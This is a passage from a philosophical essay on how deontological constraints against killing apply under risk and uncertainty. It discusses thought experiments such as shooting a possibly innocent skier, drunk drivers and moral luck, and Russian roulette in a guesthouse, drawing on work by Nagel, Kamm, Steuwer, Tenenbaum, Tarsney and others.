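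On Francis's view, then, the people along the river are protected because their claims add up. Each person's claim is small because the probability of harm is low, and if we consider people one at a time, a fairly modest saving might outweigh it. Considering people separately helps the man on the bridge, because he stands to lose his life and no number of smaller losses can outweigh that. When someone faces a one in a million risk, it mostly helps the polluter. Chappell's kind of concern would protect her better, because it extends to each person independently and therefore adds up.

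A defender of separateness could avoid this result by denying that a person's claim always weakens as her risk of harm falls. Each person along the river might have Smith's right against acts that could harm someone even if nothing abnormal happens, since it would hardly be surprising if a man who poured poison into a river poisoned somebody. Each could then object on her own behalf, however many others there were. But this right would come from the kind of danger the man creates, and the separateness of persons does not explain why anyone should have it.

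## Shooting a skier who may be innocent

A man skiing down a slope is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A woman with a rifle can save them only by shooting him dead. He may be trying to kill them, or he may not know that anyone is below. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) uses this case to argue against theories with absolute constraints. (Michael Smith is a different Smith from the one who wrote about revolvers and toasters.) The absolutist they discuss thinks that the woman ought to shoot a would-be murderer but must never kill an innocent person, even one who is unwittingly endangering others.

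In the revolver and river cases, it was uncertain whether anyone would die. Here, the woman knows that her shot will kill the skier, but not whether he has done anything to lose his protection against being killed. If an innocent person's status rules out killing him to save ten others, she needs to know whether it also rules out killing someone who is probably guilty but may be innocent.

Huemer (2010) notes in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that many absolutists, including Elizabeth Anscombe and Nozick, would let her shoot even an innocent skier, so he prefers the example of a criminal trial. Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit, and no court is ever completely certain of a defendant's guilt.

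### Any chance of innocence, or only certainty

An obvious way to model a status that no benefit can outweigh is to give a breach infinite disvalue. A millionth of infinity is still infinite, so the woman may not shoot even if the chance that the skier is innocent is one in a million. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out a worse problem. The model cannot rank shooting a man who is certainly innocent as worse than shooting one who is almost certainly guilty, because both have the same infinite expected disvalue. Tarsney observes in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that if doing one's duty has infinite positive value, an act with some chance of fulfilling a duty and some chance of breaching one has no defined expected value.

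A lexical ranking, on which the agent first minimises expected breaches of duty and considers other goods only to break ties, avoids these problems. But she must always choose the option with the smallest risk of a breach, however much other good she gives up. Kagan objected that such an agent would have to stay huddled in a corner, trying not to breathe too loudly.

At the other extreme, the constraint might apply only when an act is certain to breach it. The woman could then shoot a man who was 99 percent likely to be innocent, if enough lives were at stake. Since people are almost never certain of anything, the constraint would almost never apply.

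An absolutist might instead forbid only intentional harm to the innocent. Even a ban on the slightest chance of breaking that rule might then allow driving, since a driver can be fairly sure that he isn't trying to hit anyone. Huemer replies that this doesn't help when the agent intends harm and doubts only whether the victim is innocent. The woman could say that she doesn't intend to kill an innocent man, because his innocence isn't part of her plan. But a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering could say the same, since his plan would work just as well if everyone below turned out to be a soldier. To condemn the pilot, the absolutist has to say that intending to kill people who are probably innocent is enough, which brings back the woman's original question of how probable innocence has to be.

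### A second skier

Suppose, then, that she may shoot a skier if he is at least 95 percent likely to be guilty. One worry is that any such threshold is arbitrary. Tarsney asks how a 27 percent chance of breaking a promise could be no objection to going to a game if a 28 percent chance makes going strictly forbidden.

Jackson and Smith have a more serious objection. In their case, a second skier is heading down another path, where he will kill ten other people. Each skier is 96 percent likely to be guilty, independently of the other, so the woman may shoot either of them. But the probability that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 percent, which is below the threshold. It seems that she may shoot the first and may shoot the second, but may not shoot both. If she is a good enough shot to kill both with one bullet, it seems that the threshold rules this out, even though it permits killing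 them with two separate shots.

Huemer traces the trouble to the plausible principle that if each of two acts is appropriate whether or not you do the other, then it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases like a bomb that you can defuse by cutting either of two wires but that explodes if you cut both. The skiers don't interact in this way.

An absolutist could reply that the first shot uses up some of the risk the woman is allowed to take. In criminal trials, this would mean that one jury could convict a defendant who was 95 percent likely to be guilty, while a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence might need 99 percent. If risks taken by other people counted too, every conviction would raise the standard of proof for the next defendant.

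The same difficulty arises for any view on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 and two struggling artists who need $10,000 each. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece with her support is just under the threshold that would justify a gift, so each gift, considered separately, is a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor. But the chance of getting at least one masterpiece from the two gifts together is over the threshold, so it is right to give to both artists.

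### Whose objection the joint probability is

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individual people. Each skier could object if he were too likely to be innocent, but neither is. The 8 percent chance that at least one of them is innocent gives nobody else grounds to object, because a pair of skiers is not a further person with rights. So the woman may shoot both, whether with one bullet or two.

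This part of the reply does follow from a victim-focused rationale, because nobody has a complaint based on a probability that concerns no particular person. Steuwer made a similar point against ex post complaints about the polluted river.

It is less clear why a 4 percent chance of innocence should be low enough. If the first skier is innocent, he has done nothing to lose his status, and he can say so with complete confidence. The woman can answer that she had to act on her evidence. This is a good answer if others owe him only a duty not to kill him without strong evidence of guilt, but a victim-focused theorist has to argue for that limit. The argument would presumably have to rely on the need to save the ten people below, since a 4 percent chance of killing an innocent man would be hard to justify if nobody needed saving. In that case, the skier's status does not set the threshold by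 itself.

Huemer gives a counterexample to the rule that nobody may expose any one person to more than a certain risk of having his rights violated. Suppose the limit is 10 percent. A soldier in a just war can end it either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being a non-combatant, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids the shooting but allows destroying a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10 percent.

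Aboodi and colleagues could answer that their threshold applies to doubts about guilt. The soldier has no such doubts about the cities, because he knows that anyone he kills there will be innocent.

A case from Tarsney is harder for views that apply a threshold to each person's objection. Suppose a thousand people each threaten ten others, and a woman can press a button that kills all thousand. She knows that exactly ten of the thousand are innocent, but not which ten. Each is 99 percent likely to be guilty, so on these views nobody's objection meets the threshold and she may press the button. If she learned the ten names, she would no longer be permitted to press it. Tarsney finds it extremely implausible that she may kill the ten only as long as she avoids finding out who they are.

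This is a particular problem for a victim-focused theorist. Nobody knows whether either skier is innocent, but the woman at the button knows that ten of her victims have their full status and that she will act against it ten times. In Steuwer's terms, the ten are doomed, since chance plays no part in which of them are innocent. On his view, her ignorance does not weaken their complaints. Aboodi and colleagues can keep their answer about the two skiers, but they would need a further principle to protect these ten people, whom the agent knows to exist but cannot identify.

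### Which rules can keep a constraint

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, looks for rules that an absolutist could use. He requires a rule to give a verdict on every act, to permit some acts that might breach a constraint, and to forbid some acts that are not certain to breach one. It must also give morally equivalent acts the same verdict, so it can't judge the same acts differently when they are described separately or together. If an agent has to choose between two acts that do equal good, the rule must permit only the less wrongful one.

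He proves that no rule can meet these conditions if it judges each act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, regardless of the alternatives. Such a rule must draw a line at some level of risk, and the combined risk of enough acts below the line will exceed it. The proof assumes that a series of acts has no moral properties beyond those of its members, and that each act's properties count the same whatever else the agent does. Lee-Stronach allows that an absolutist could escape this result by treating one level of description as privileged. Aboodi and colleagues in effect offer a reason to do this, namely that the morally basic units are the people acted upon.

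Such rules also fail when every option exceeds their threshold. Suppose the woman has to shoot one of two skiers, one 30 percent likely to be innocent and the other 60 percent. A rule that forbids both shots doesn't help her choose, though shooting the first skier is plainly less bad.

Weighing expected moral value settles that choice. Suppose that killing an innocent person counts as heavily as letting a hundred people die. A 4 percent chance that the skier is innocent then counts as heavily as letting four people die, and saving ten lives outweighs it. With two skiers, the risk counts as heavily as letting eight people die, and shooting both saves twenty, so shooting both is permissible for the same reason as shooting one. But the same rule would permit the woman to shoot a man she knew to be innocent to save 101 people. Lee-Stronach proves that a rule of this kind can't preserve an absolute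 constraint if the value of each good is independent of what comes with it, because enough goods will outweigh any finite wrong.

Huemer recommends this moderate position. Tarsney thinks it gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology, and Sergio Tenenbaum rejects multiplying by probability. The position is not absolute, but that need not trouble those who, like Nagel, already accept that inviolability has limits.

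Lee-Stronach proves that two other kinds of rule available to absolutists meet all his conditions. One of them, the lexical ranking, permits a risk when every alternative is at least as risky, so it meets the requirement to permit some risks. In the skier's case, however, it forbids the shot if there is any chance that he is innocent, unless leaving the ten to die would also breach a duty. Lee-Stronach admits that under this rule even a slight prospect of doing right takes priority over any amount of good, including good that is certain.

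The other kind puts an upper limit on how much good can count in favour of a wrongful act. Suppose that killing an innocent person has a value of minus 100, that saving one group of ten has a value of 45, and that saving each further group is worth half as much as saving the one before. The total always stays below 90, so no number of lives saved can justify killing a man who is certainly innocent. Shooting a skier who has a 4 percent chance of being innocent has a value of only minus 4, so the woman may shoot the first skier to save ten people. If there are several skiers and the limit covers everyone she saves, she may also shoot the second, third and fourth. But saving the ten people in the fifth skier's path is worth less than 3, which is too little to outweigh the minus 4, so she must let them die.

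Lee-Stronach defends the limit with an idea he finds in Kant and Kamm, that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong. This may explain why saving lives counts for less when the rescuer wrongs someone to do it, but not why saving the fifth group should count for less than saving the first, when each of the five skiers is equally likely to be innocent.

### Dignity, price and insignificant risks

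Kant held that things have a price and can be replaced by something of equal value, whereas persons have a dignity that has no equivalent. A Kantian who is certain of the results of her acts can respect this difference by never trading a person's life for a material benefit. But even driving to buy groceries puts somebody's life at slight risk. In *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Bjorndahl, London and Zollman (2017) propose that some risks to dignity are morally insignificant, so an agent may take them for a material benefit without giving up the core Kantian commitments.

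Their model applies to choices between persons and things, and it assumes that risks to persons can be small enough to set aside. They distinguish their question from tragic cases, in which respect for one person conflicts with respect for another. The model therefore fits the case of making toast better than the case of shooting the skier, because the people in the avalanche's path have dignity too.

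Barrington groups this proposal with other views that ignore small probabilities, and objects to all of them with an example about two military commanders, Boris and Doris. Each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4 percent chance of going astray, and the threshold for ignoring a risk is 0.3 percent. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians. Doris's will hit one of two buildings, with equal probability, one with 99 civilians and the other with 101. Each of her two possible disasters has a probability of only 0.2 percent, so she may ignore both and fire, whereas Boris may not.

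Doris may no longer fire if we treat the two disasters as a single possibility, that civilians die. But treating the skiers the same way gives the 8 percent chance that the woman kills someone innocent. Aboodi and colleagues avoid that result by considering people one at a time. If they did so here, they would apparently have to let Doris fire, because each civilian near her test site faces half the risk of each civilian near Boris's, although the expected number of deaths is 0.4 at both sites.

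In *Absolutist AI* (2023), a later paper that argues for building absolute constraints into AI systems, Barrington proposes rounding the expected number of breaches instead of ignoring small probabilities. His rule treats Boris and Doris alike, and it distinguishes a small risk of killing one person from the same risk of killing a billion. But the two skiers are still a problem for this rule, because if the woman rounds to the nearest tenth, the 0.04 innocent deaths expected from one shot become zero, while the 0.08 expected from two become 0.1. Barrington suggests finer rounding for agents who have already taken risks, but this would again make whether a defendant is convicted depend on the jury's earlier verdicts.

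### A threshold from stochastic dominance

Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from a principle that hardly anyone rejects, that it is irrational to choose an option when another available option stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. The heads ticket does better if the coin lands heads, but the tails ticket gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2.

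In Tarsney's main example, a man has tickets for a big game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. Going to the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise is better than any such outcome, and breaking one is worse. Suppose the probability that he promised is 50 percent. If he paints, he has a 50 percent chance of keeping a promise and otherwise gets 5. If he goes to the game, he has a 50 percent chance of breaking a promise and otherwise gets 20. Both options have a 50 percent chance of being worth at least 20, but painting is more likely to be worth at least 5 and more likely to be as good as keeping a promise, so it dominates. If the probability that he promised is 49 percent, painting no longer dominates, because the game has a 51 percent chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 49 percent chance.

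The threshold is therefore 50 percent in this simple case, and small risks don't paralyse the agent. But the argument assumes that keeping the promise is better than any ordinary good, as well as that breaking it is worse than any ordinary bad. If keeping it were merely neutral, painting could never be worth as much as attending the game with a clear conscience, so painting would not dominate. The assumption that compliance is so valuable is a poor fit for the constraint against killing, which people ordinarily keep by doing nothing. The threshold is also very lax. Tarsney agrees that a judge should not sentence someone who has a 49 percent chance of being innocent, and offers the result as a minimum to which absolutists may add stricter requirements.

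Tarsney evaluates the choice about each skier separately. He argues that deontologists already evaluate choices this way when they say that a person may not tell a lie now to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. The woman can decide whether to shoot each skier independently, so on his view she makes two choices even if she carries them out with one bullet. But if she can only shoot both or neither, she has a single choice, and the 8 percent chance of killing someone innocent counts against shooting. So she may kill both with one bullet only if she could also have shot them separately. Tarsney accepts that this is very counterintuitive.

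An agent-focused theorist may be able to accept this, since the constraint then depends on what the agent is choosing. It is much harder to explain to the skiers. Neither becomes more likely to be innocent when the woman loses the option of shooting only the other, and on the view of Aboodi and colleagues she is still permitted to shoot both.

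## The driver who kills and the driver who does not

Most people who endanger others never hurt anyone. This is awkward for agent-focused rationales for constraints, and a case in Bernard Williams's essay "Moral Luck", reproduced on the website Information Philosopher, helps to show why. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams thinks that the driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab, and that he may want to make amends. His friends will rightly try to persuade him that his position is much like a spectator's, but they would have doubts about him if he agreed too readily. Williams calls the driver's feeling agent-regret. People can feel it only about their own past actions, including those that caused harm by accident.

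Suppose a second driver takes the same lorry down the same road with the same care, and no child runs out. He imposes the same risk and has nothing to regret. Since both men drove carefully, neither seems to have done anything wrong. Nagel's *Moral Luck*, which shares its title with Williams's essay, adds a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. If he kills people there, he is to blame for their deaths and will probably be charged with manslaughter. If the pavement is empty, he has committed a much less serious offence, although he was just as reckless.

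### Being the author of a death

Perhaps a constraint against killing exists because each of us has a special responsibility for the harm we ourselves cause. Williams's driver makes this idea attractive, because his link to the child's death seems to matter even though he was not at fault. Steuwer similarly writes that having done harm is a stain on a person's moral record, not just a bad thing that happened to them.

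But whether someone caused a death is a poor guide to whether he broke a constraint. The careful driver caused a death but broke no constraint, at least none that could have required him to drive differently. The drunk driver on the empty pavement caused no death, so he has none to answer for. We could add that a constraint forbids only deaths caused through some fault, which would clear the careful driver. But whether a drunk driver had broken the constraint would still depend on whether anybody happened to be on the pavement.

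Nagel thinks that moral judgements often depend on luck in this way. A father who has left the bath running with his baby in it knows, as he runs upstairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if not. He can state both verdicts before he opens the door, so the harsher one would not be just a reaction to the shock of finding the baby dead. Nagel also thinks we are right to feel that people can't be more to blame because of things outside their control, and he does not claim to reconcile the two thoughts. A constraint faces a further problem, because the father needed to know whether he was permitted to leave the room, and he could not have learned that from either verdict.

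A defender could answer that anyone with a special reason not to kill also has a weaker reason not to risk killing. The drunk driver then had a reason to stay off the road, whatever happened afterwards. But this makes the constraint look like an aim to minimize one's own expected killings, which the man in Kamm's bomb case could serve by killing a sixth person. It also gives an odd account of what the drunk driver did. Nagel says that someone who makes a momentous decision under uncertainty takes his life, or his moral position, into his hands. If the driver had gambled only with his moral position, he could look back at the empty pavement and conclude that he had won, but anyone who lived on that street would think he had gambled with their lives.

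### Aiming at a child's pain

Nagel's own rationale for constraints does not have this problem, because it concerns what an agent aims at. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, his 1979 Tanner Lectures, he describes a driver whose passengers are badly injured in an accident. The driver runs to an isolated house for help and finds an old woman looking after her small grandchild. She has no phone, but there is a car in the garage. Frightened by his desperation, she locks herself in the bathroom, leaving him alone with the child, and he can't find the car keys. It occurs to him that she might say where they are if he twisted the child's arm outside the bathroom door.

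A twisted arm is a minor evil compared with the man's friends not reaching a hospital, yet Nagel finds it hard not to see the choice as a serious dilemma. He explains this by the difference between aiming at a result and knowingly producing it. Someone who aims at a result has to adjust his actions if they stop producing it. If the child felt nothing, the man would have to twist harder or try the other arm. But "the essence of evil is that it should repel us", so if an evil guides our actions at all, we should be moving away from it. When the child shouts that it hurts, he gives the man a reason to stop, but that pain is also the man's reason to continue.

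One objection is that the man aims at the pain only as a means, so he is really guided by the good of saving his friends. Nagel grants that this seems right if we look at the act from outside, as if the man were only choosing among ways the world could go. But the man also has to act as a particular person, and at that moment he would be trying to cause pain. Nagel regards the conflict between these points of view as a real dilemma with no natural resolution.

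This account doesn't require the harm to occur. If a sniper fires at a man and a bird flies into the bullet's path, the aim of killing the man guided the sniper just as much as if the bullet had hit him. The account therefore applies to attempts with very little chance of success, and it doesn't make the constraint depend on luck.

But it does not apply to any of the drivers. A man delivering furniture does not look for another street if he finds this one empty of children, and he has no reason to speed up if a child shouts at him to stop. The same is true of the drunk. Nagel accepts that, in general, a harm someone foresees but does not aim at does not come under a constraint, though it may be objectionable for impersonal reasons. If even a death that a driver is sure he will cause can fall outside the constraint, so can a small risk of one. Allie's demolition and the poisoned river also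 fall outside it.

Russian roulette played for the thrill is harder to classify. If the player noticed that he had forgotten to load the gun, he would load it, so he aims to create danger, though not to kill. Whether he is aiming at an evil depends on whether being in danger is bad for the sleeper in itself, which Perry and Rowe would deny. Steuwer suggests a refinement that may help, drawn from William FitzPatrick's defence of the principle of double effect. It replaces the question of whether the agent has an evil intention with the question of whether he has a justification that does not require one. A driver can say that someone needs the furniture, whereas the roulette player can say nothing in favour of his game without mentioning the danger.

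### What the victim can say to the agent

Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, defends an account that begins with the agent's responsibility for their own actions but depends on what each victim could say to the agent. He had set it out in his thesis, *One-by-One*, using a variation on Nagel's case. A man driving an injured stranger to hospital passes the house and sees the grandmother about to twist the child's arm. If he stops to prevent it, the stranger will go on suffering much greater pain. Steuwer thinks the man need not stop. But if the man's own car had broken down, he would not be allowed to twist the child's arm to get the keys. The child's pain is the same in both cases, but if the man twisted his arm, the child could complain that the man was hurting him, and if the man drove past, only that he was not helping.

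Similarly, the man on the bridge could complain that the woman would be killing him. The five people on the track can also complain about being killed, but that complaint is against the murderer. Their only complaint against the woman is that she failed to save them, which Steuwer thinks is less serious. He borrows Ronald Dworkin's comparison of people to swimmers in separate lanes. Swimmers must sometimes cross into another lane to help someone, but the rule against crossing to interfere is much stricter.

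Kamm's bomber seems to be a problem for this account, because all six people could complain that he would be killing them. Steuwer replies that the man has already planted the bomb. He compares him with a woman who has stabbed someone and is now deciding whether to give first aid to her victim, who will otherwise bleed to death in half an hour. If she does nothing, she is now allowing a death, just as a stranger facing the same choice would be. What she does next may determine whether the stabbing was a killing, much as a goalkeeper may determine whether a shot was a goal, but killing this victim is not one of the options she has now. Similarly, the bomber has to choose between killing the sixth person and allowing five to die.

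The five can add that he would be letting himself become their killer. Steuwer agrees that this gives him a special duty to them. Someone who wrongly sprains a stranger's ankle ought to drive the stranger to hospital, even though a passer-by need not. But special duties do not override other people's claims. For example, a hospital administrator may not move her husband up the waiting list for a kidney. Steuwer also thinks it does not matter that the bomber has five victims, because the bomber owes his duty to each of them separately, and his duty to any one of them would not justify killing someone else to save that person.

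This reply does not cover Kamm's trolley driver, who would be killing people now whether or not he pressed the button. But Steuwer limits his account to killings that are intentional or that use the victim as a means, so he could still say that the driver would be killing as a means only if he pressed the button.

Steuwer's account also has to answer the charge of self-indulgence. Nagel asked what gives a man the right to value clean hands above the lives of many people. Steuwer agrees that an agent who asks how many killings will be on his record is asking the wrong question. On his account, the woman on the bridge should be thinking about the man beside her and the complaint he could make to her. If he wanted to die, he would no longer have the complaint on which the constraint depends, but if her concern were clean hands, she would apparently still have a reason not to kill him.

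This is a good reply to the charge, but it makes the account less purely agent-focused than it first appears. The agent's responsibility explains why the man's complaint is against her and not someone else. But the content of his complaint must come from what he has a claim against, and a claim against being killed is not automatically a claim against being endangered.

### Who has the complaint before anyone gets hurt

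Steuwer limits his account to intentional killings, so it leaves out all the drivers, as Nagel's does. He sets this limit to leave room for the view that a bystander may turn a trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person. But the idea that complaints are addressed to particular people could also apply to unintentional killings and to risks. A woman waiting at a bus stop can complain to a drunk driver that he is endangering her life. Her complaint against a policeman who fails to stop him is different and usually weaker. She has both complaints before the car reaches her, so the relation between agent and would-be victim can exist before any injury.

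Steuwer has a further reason to let it exist that early. He thinks morality should answer the question "What should I do?", which people ask before they act. He also says a harm caused by an unforeseeable fluke should not make an innocent act impermissible. On this view, the careful lorry driver did not act wrongly by setting off, even though he killed a child. By the same reasoning, the drunk driver can't defend himself by pointing out that nobody was on the pavement.

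It fits less easily with Steuwer's view that only objective risk reduces a complaint. Suppose a lorry has a hidden fault that makes its brakes certain to fail at the foot of a hill, where a child is asleep in a parked car. The objective risk to the child is very high, so the child's complaint should be close to full strength. If the driver could not have known about the fault, the complaint does not seem to affect what he should have done. Steuwer could say that the child has the complaint but the driver may ignore it. Steuwer would then need to explain how the driver's evidence affects which complaints count, since on his view it does not affect how strong they are.

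The roulette and lorry cases also differ in whom the relation is with. The roulette player is pointing a gun at one sleeping woman. When a lorry driver leaves the depot, it may not yet be determined which child, if any, will run into the road. On Steuwer's view, the driver would therefore stand in a relation to everyone along his route, and each of them would have a weak complaint.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, describes another driver, whose case shows how much can go wrong if we consider only these weak complaints. City officials tell the man that his car contains a deadly virus, which will escape if he drives now. At any time, exactly one person in the world is not immune. The virus will pass from host to host until it reaches someone who is not immune at that moment, and will kill that person. If the man drives to the shop for running shoes, he is almost certain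 to kill somebody within an hour, though each person's risk is only about one in seven billion. Tenenbaum thinks the man obviously may not go. He argues that if the risk materialises, a particular person will have a claim against the driver, and the driver must have anticipated this.

If the virus's route is a matter of chance, Steuwer would deny that the driver could address the future victim when he sets off. Steuwer could appeal instead to seven billion small complaints, but he allows complaints to add up only when each is comparable in strength to the interest on the other side. One seven-billionth of an eighty-year life is about a third of a second. If that is too little to be comparable to the driver's interest in a pair of running shoes, Steuwer's view seems to permit the trip.

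At the other extreme, a drunk might speed through a place where, without his knowing it, there is nobody for miles, so nobody has a complaint. Steuwer says of works of art that our special responsibility for our actions also holds when no persons are involved, and that there may even be constraints against destroying cultural heritage to save more of it. He could apply this to the drunk, who may then have acted wrongly without wronging anyone. But Steuwer thinks there are fewer constraints in such cases, because so much of a constraint's force comes from the relation to a victim.

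### Risking a death as a different act

Tenenbaum thinks the usual way of extending constraints to risk, which he calls the multiplicative model, is mistaken from the start. On this model, whether an act is right depends on multiplying a value by a probability, as in McCarthy's formula, so risking a death is treated like killing but given less weight the less likely the death is. This makes sense for someone trying to maximise something, such as an investor comparing expected returns. But someone who objects to lying because it is disrespectful is not trying to minimise total disrespect. Her view does not imply that raising the probability of telling a lie is disrespectful, let alone that the disrespect is proportional to the probability.

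Tenenbaum thinks that constraints apply to kinds of intentional action, and that what people know affects which actions they can take. He imagines remembering that he promised to do something for his wife but not what it was. His best guess, though not a very likely one, is that he promised to buy yogurt. He doubts that he must buy yogurt just because this gives him the best chance of keeping his promise. He can buy it hoping that this is what he promised, but that is a different act from keeping the promise, which he can't do intentionally until he knows what it was.

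Likewise, Tenenbaum treats killing someone, endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk as different acts with different rules. For illustration, he suggests that one must not kill, may endanger a life only to secure a very significant good, and may impose trivial risks for small goods. In his main example, a truck is carrying food to a town with a famine, and the food may arrive too late unless the driver crosses farmland where children often play. The driver sits too high up to see them, and Tenenbaum thinks he may not cross. During the September harvest, however, a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away, and Tenenbaum thinks the driver must then cross.

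A defender of the multiplicative model would say that the danger to the children has fallen far enough for the benefits to outweigh it. Tenenbaum agrees that a lower risk can make an act permissible, and that raising the risk to the children could never make the crossing easier to justify. But he thinks the lower probability matters because it changes what the driver is doing. In September the driver is no longer endangering children, though he can't guarantee that none will be there.

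This view handles the four drivers better than the other agent-focused accounts do. The two careful men both imposed a trivial risk for an ordinary purpose, and the two drunk men both endangered people without a good reason. Tenenbaum's view does not require that the drunk men aimed at harm, and he thinks a person who knowingly kills breaks the rule against killing even if the death is a side effect. But a drunk man who kills somebody usually did not know that he would, so he has apparently broken only the rule against endangering people, which he would also have broken if the pavement had been empty. Nagel would object that he is also responsible for the death.

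Tenenbaum's kinds of action do not simply correspond to ranges of probability. He says he is such a bad shot that a man might be more likely to die if Tenenbaum drove him home than if he fired at the man a few times from ten metres away. Even so, only the shooting would count as endangering the man. If this is right, it could also explain why playing low-odds roulette on a neighbour differs from making toast.

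It is less clear what makes an act endangering. Tenenbaum is confident that holding a baby out of a high window for some fresh air objectionably endangers it and that taking a child white-water rafting does not, though he has no idea how the risks compare. He guesses that part of the difference is that the fun of rafting is inseparable from its risks. But the fun of Russian roulette is inseparable from its risks too. One could reply that the child on the raft shares the fun and the sleeper does not, but then we need to know who benefits before we can say whether someone has been endangered. We may be calling an act "endangering" only after deciding that it is wrong.

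Tenenbaum raises another difficulty for his own view. He imagines charging children to pet his llama, Larry, which he knows does not spit. One child, Laura, would cry for days if it spat at her. A friend then tells him that Laura has a severe allergy and that llama saliva would leave her in agony for the rest of her life. It now seems that he should not let her near Larry, although he has learned nothing new about the llama. This is easy to explain on the multiplicative model, because the same small probability now applies to a much worse harm. Tenenbaum suggests that when so much is at stake, he may no longer know that Larry won't spit. Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge depends on the stakes in this way, and he does not try to settle the matter. Even if it does, the simplest reason to keep Laura away is that she might be left in agony for life.

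The hardest cases for him involve repetition. Pulling the trigger of a six-chamber revolver with four bullets in it gives a 67 percent chance of a shot. Pulling the triggers of 220 revolvers once each, with one bullet in 200 chambers in each revolver, gives about the same chance of at least one shot, although each pull carries a risk of only half a percent. If half a percent were a trivial risk, it would apparently be permissible to pull all 220 triggers, one at a time.

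Tenenbaum replies that a series of acts can itself be an act, and can be wrong even if each step would be permissible on its own. He imagines taking his dog to an office where an unknown colleague has an allergy that would be dangerous only if the colleague got stuck in a lift with him and the dog. He may take the dog up in the lift to his desk now and then. If he becomes the lift operator, he may not keep the dog with him all day, even though each ride is as safe as before. If the colleague fell ill after one of the occasional rides, he could apologise and call it a tragic coincidence, but he could not say this as the lift operator.

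The careful lorry driver could say it to the child's parents. It is less clear whether his employer could, if it sends out hundreds of lorries a day and can expect one to kill a child every few years. Tenenbaum thinks that declaring a war is an essentially different act from fighting each battle, but that firing many nearly empty revolvers is not essentially different from firing one that is nearly full. He gives no general test for when a series of acts counts as a further act, or for which rule then applies to it.

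## Exposing one person to risk to stop five others being exposed

Six people are asleep in separate rooms of a guesthouse. In each of the first five rooms, a man is about to spin the cylinder of a thousand-chamber revolver that holds one bullet, point the gun at the sleeper and pull the trigger once. Nora is in the sixth room with the same kind of revolver. The men have promised to put their guns away if she does the same to Iris, the sleeper in her room. Nora knows that they will keep their word and that nothing else will stop them.

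This is Scheffler's puzzle with a one-in-a-thousand risk of death in place of a certain harm. If Nora plays, Iris's risk rises from zero to 0.1 percent, and the risk to each of the other five falls from 0.1 percent to zero. The expected number of deaths falls from 0.005 to 0.001. Someone who wants to minimise breaches of people's claims against risk will tell Nora to play, but if the constraint against killing extends to risks like this one, she must refuse.

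In hindsight, Nora's choice may look different from the choice on the bridge. If the woman there pushes the man, five people will be alive because of it. If Nora plays and the gun fires, Iris will probably have died to save nobody, because there is about a 99.5 percent chance that none of the other five guns would have fired. But if Nora refused and one of the men shot someone, she would also find it hard to face that person's parents, who could point out that Iris would almost certainly have been fine.

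### Inviolability against risk

Kamm argued that permitting people to kill one person to stop five killings would lower everyone's status. Only two of her six premises change when exposure to risk replaces killing. Premise 2 becomes the claim that the fewer the circumstances in which others may expose a person to a risk of death without her consent, the more inviolable she is. Premise 4 becomes the claim that permitting people to expose one person to a risk to stop five others from facing the same risk increases the number of circumstances in which they may expose a person to risk.

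Premise 1, that a person's status depends on what others may do to her, and premise 3, that everyone is equally inviolable, are as plausible here as they were for killing. But the new premise 2 oddly implies that people would be most inviolable in this way under a morality that never let anyone drive, cook or light a fire near anyone else. A total ban on killing is much easier to live with, since most people never kill anybody. A ban on all risk would also restrict the people it protected. If, as Quinn thought, each person should have the main say over her own body and mind, she loses some of that say when she may not leave the house. So a defender of the argument has to explain which risks people's status rules out, and premise 2 doesn't help with that.

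Premise 4 is true, but the permission it describes may not lower anyone's status by much. Any livable morality lets people endanger one another for small benefits. On McCarthy's figures, a man who drives past Iris's house for pleasure exposes her to a one-in-a-million risk of death each time. If he does this every Sunday for nineteen years, he exposes her to about the same total risk as Nora would. If that is consistent with Iris's status, it is hard to see why exposing her to an equal risk to stop five other people being exposed would not be.

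A defender of the constraint can answer that Nora would be treating Iris differently from how the driver does. The driver would be just as happy if Iris were away, but Nora needs her to be in danger, because that is what the men are demanding. Having to put up with traffic does not make a person someone whose life others may gamble with whenever it is useful. This seems right, but it narrows the argument, because Premise 4 now has to be about using a person by endangering her. A permission to endanger people as a side effect need not lower their status.

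Premise 5, that more inviolable beings have greater worth if other things are equal, still faces Kagan's objection about saveability, since Nora's playing would make people easier to protect from risk. Premise 6, that people do have this worth, has less support than before, because it rested on confident judgements about cases like the one on the bridge, and it is hard to be as confident that Nora must refuse.

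One way to support it is to treat inviolability as a matter of degree. Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* gives the example of a constraint that permits taking a chance *n* of murdering someone only to save at least *n* × 1,000 lives. In Portmore's illustration, a woman can spin a wheel that will certainly save 499 lives but has a 50 percent chance of killing an innocent bystander. She may not spin it, because a 50 percent chance requires saving at least 500 lives. Under the same constraint, Nora would have to save at least one life to justify her one-in-a-thousand chance of killing Iris, and she can expect to save only 0.005. The constraint forbids her to play for the same reason it forbids the push on the bridge, which saves five lives when it would have to save a thousand.

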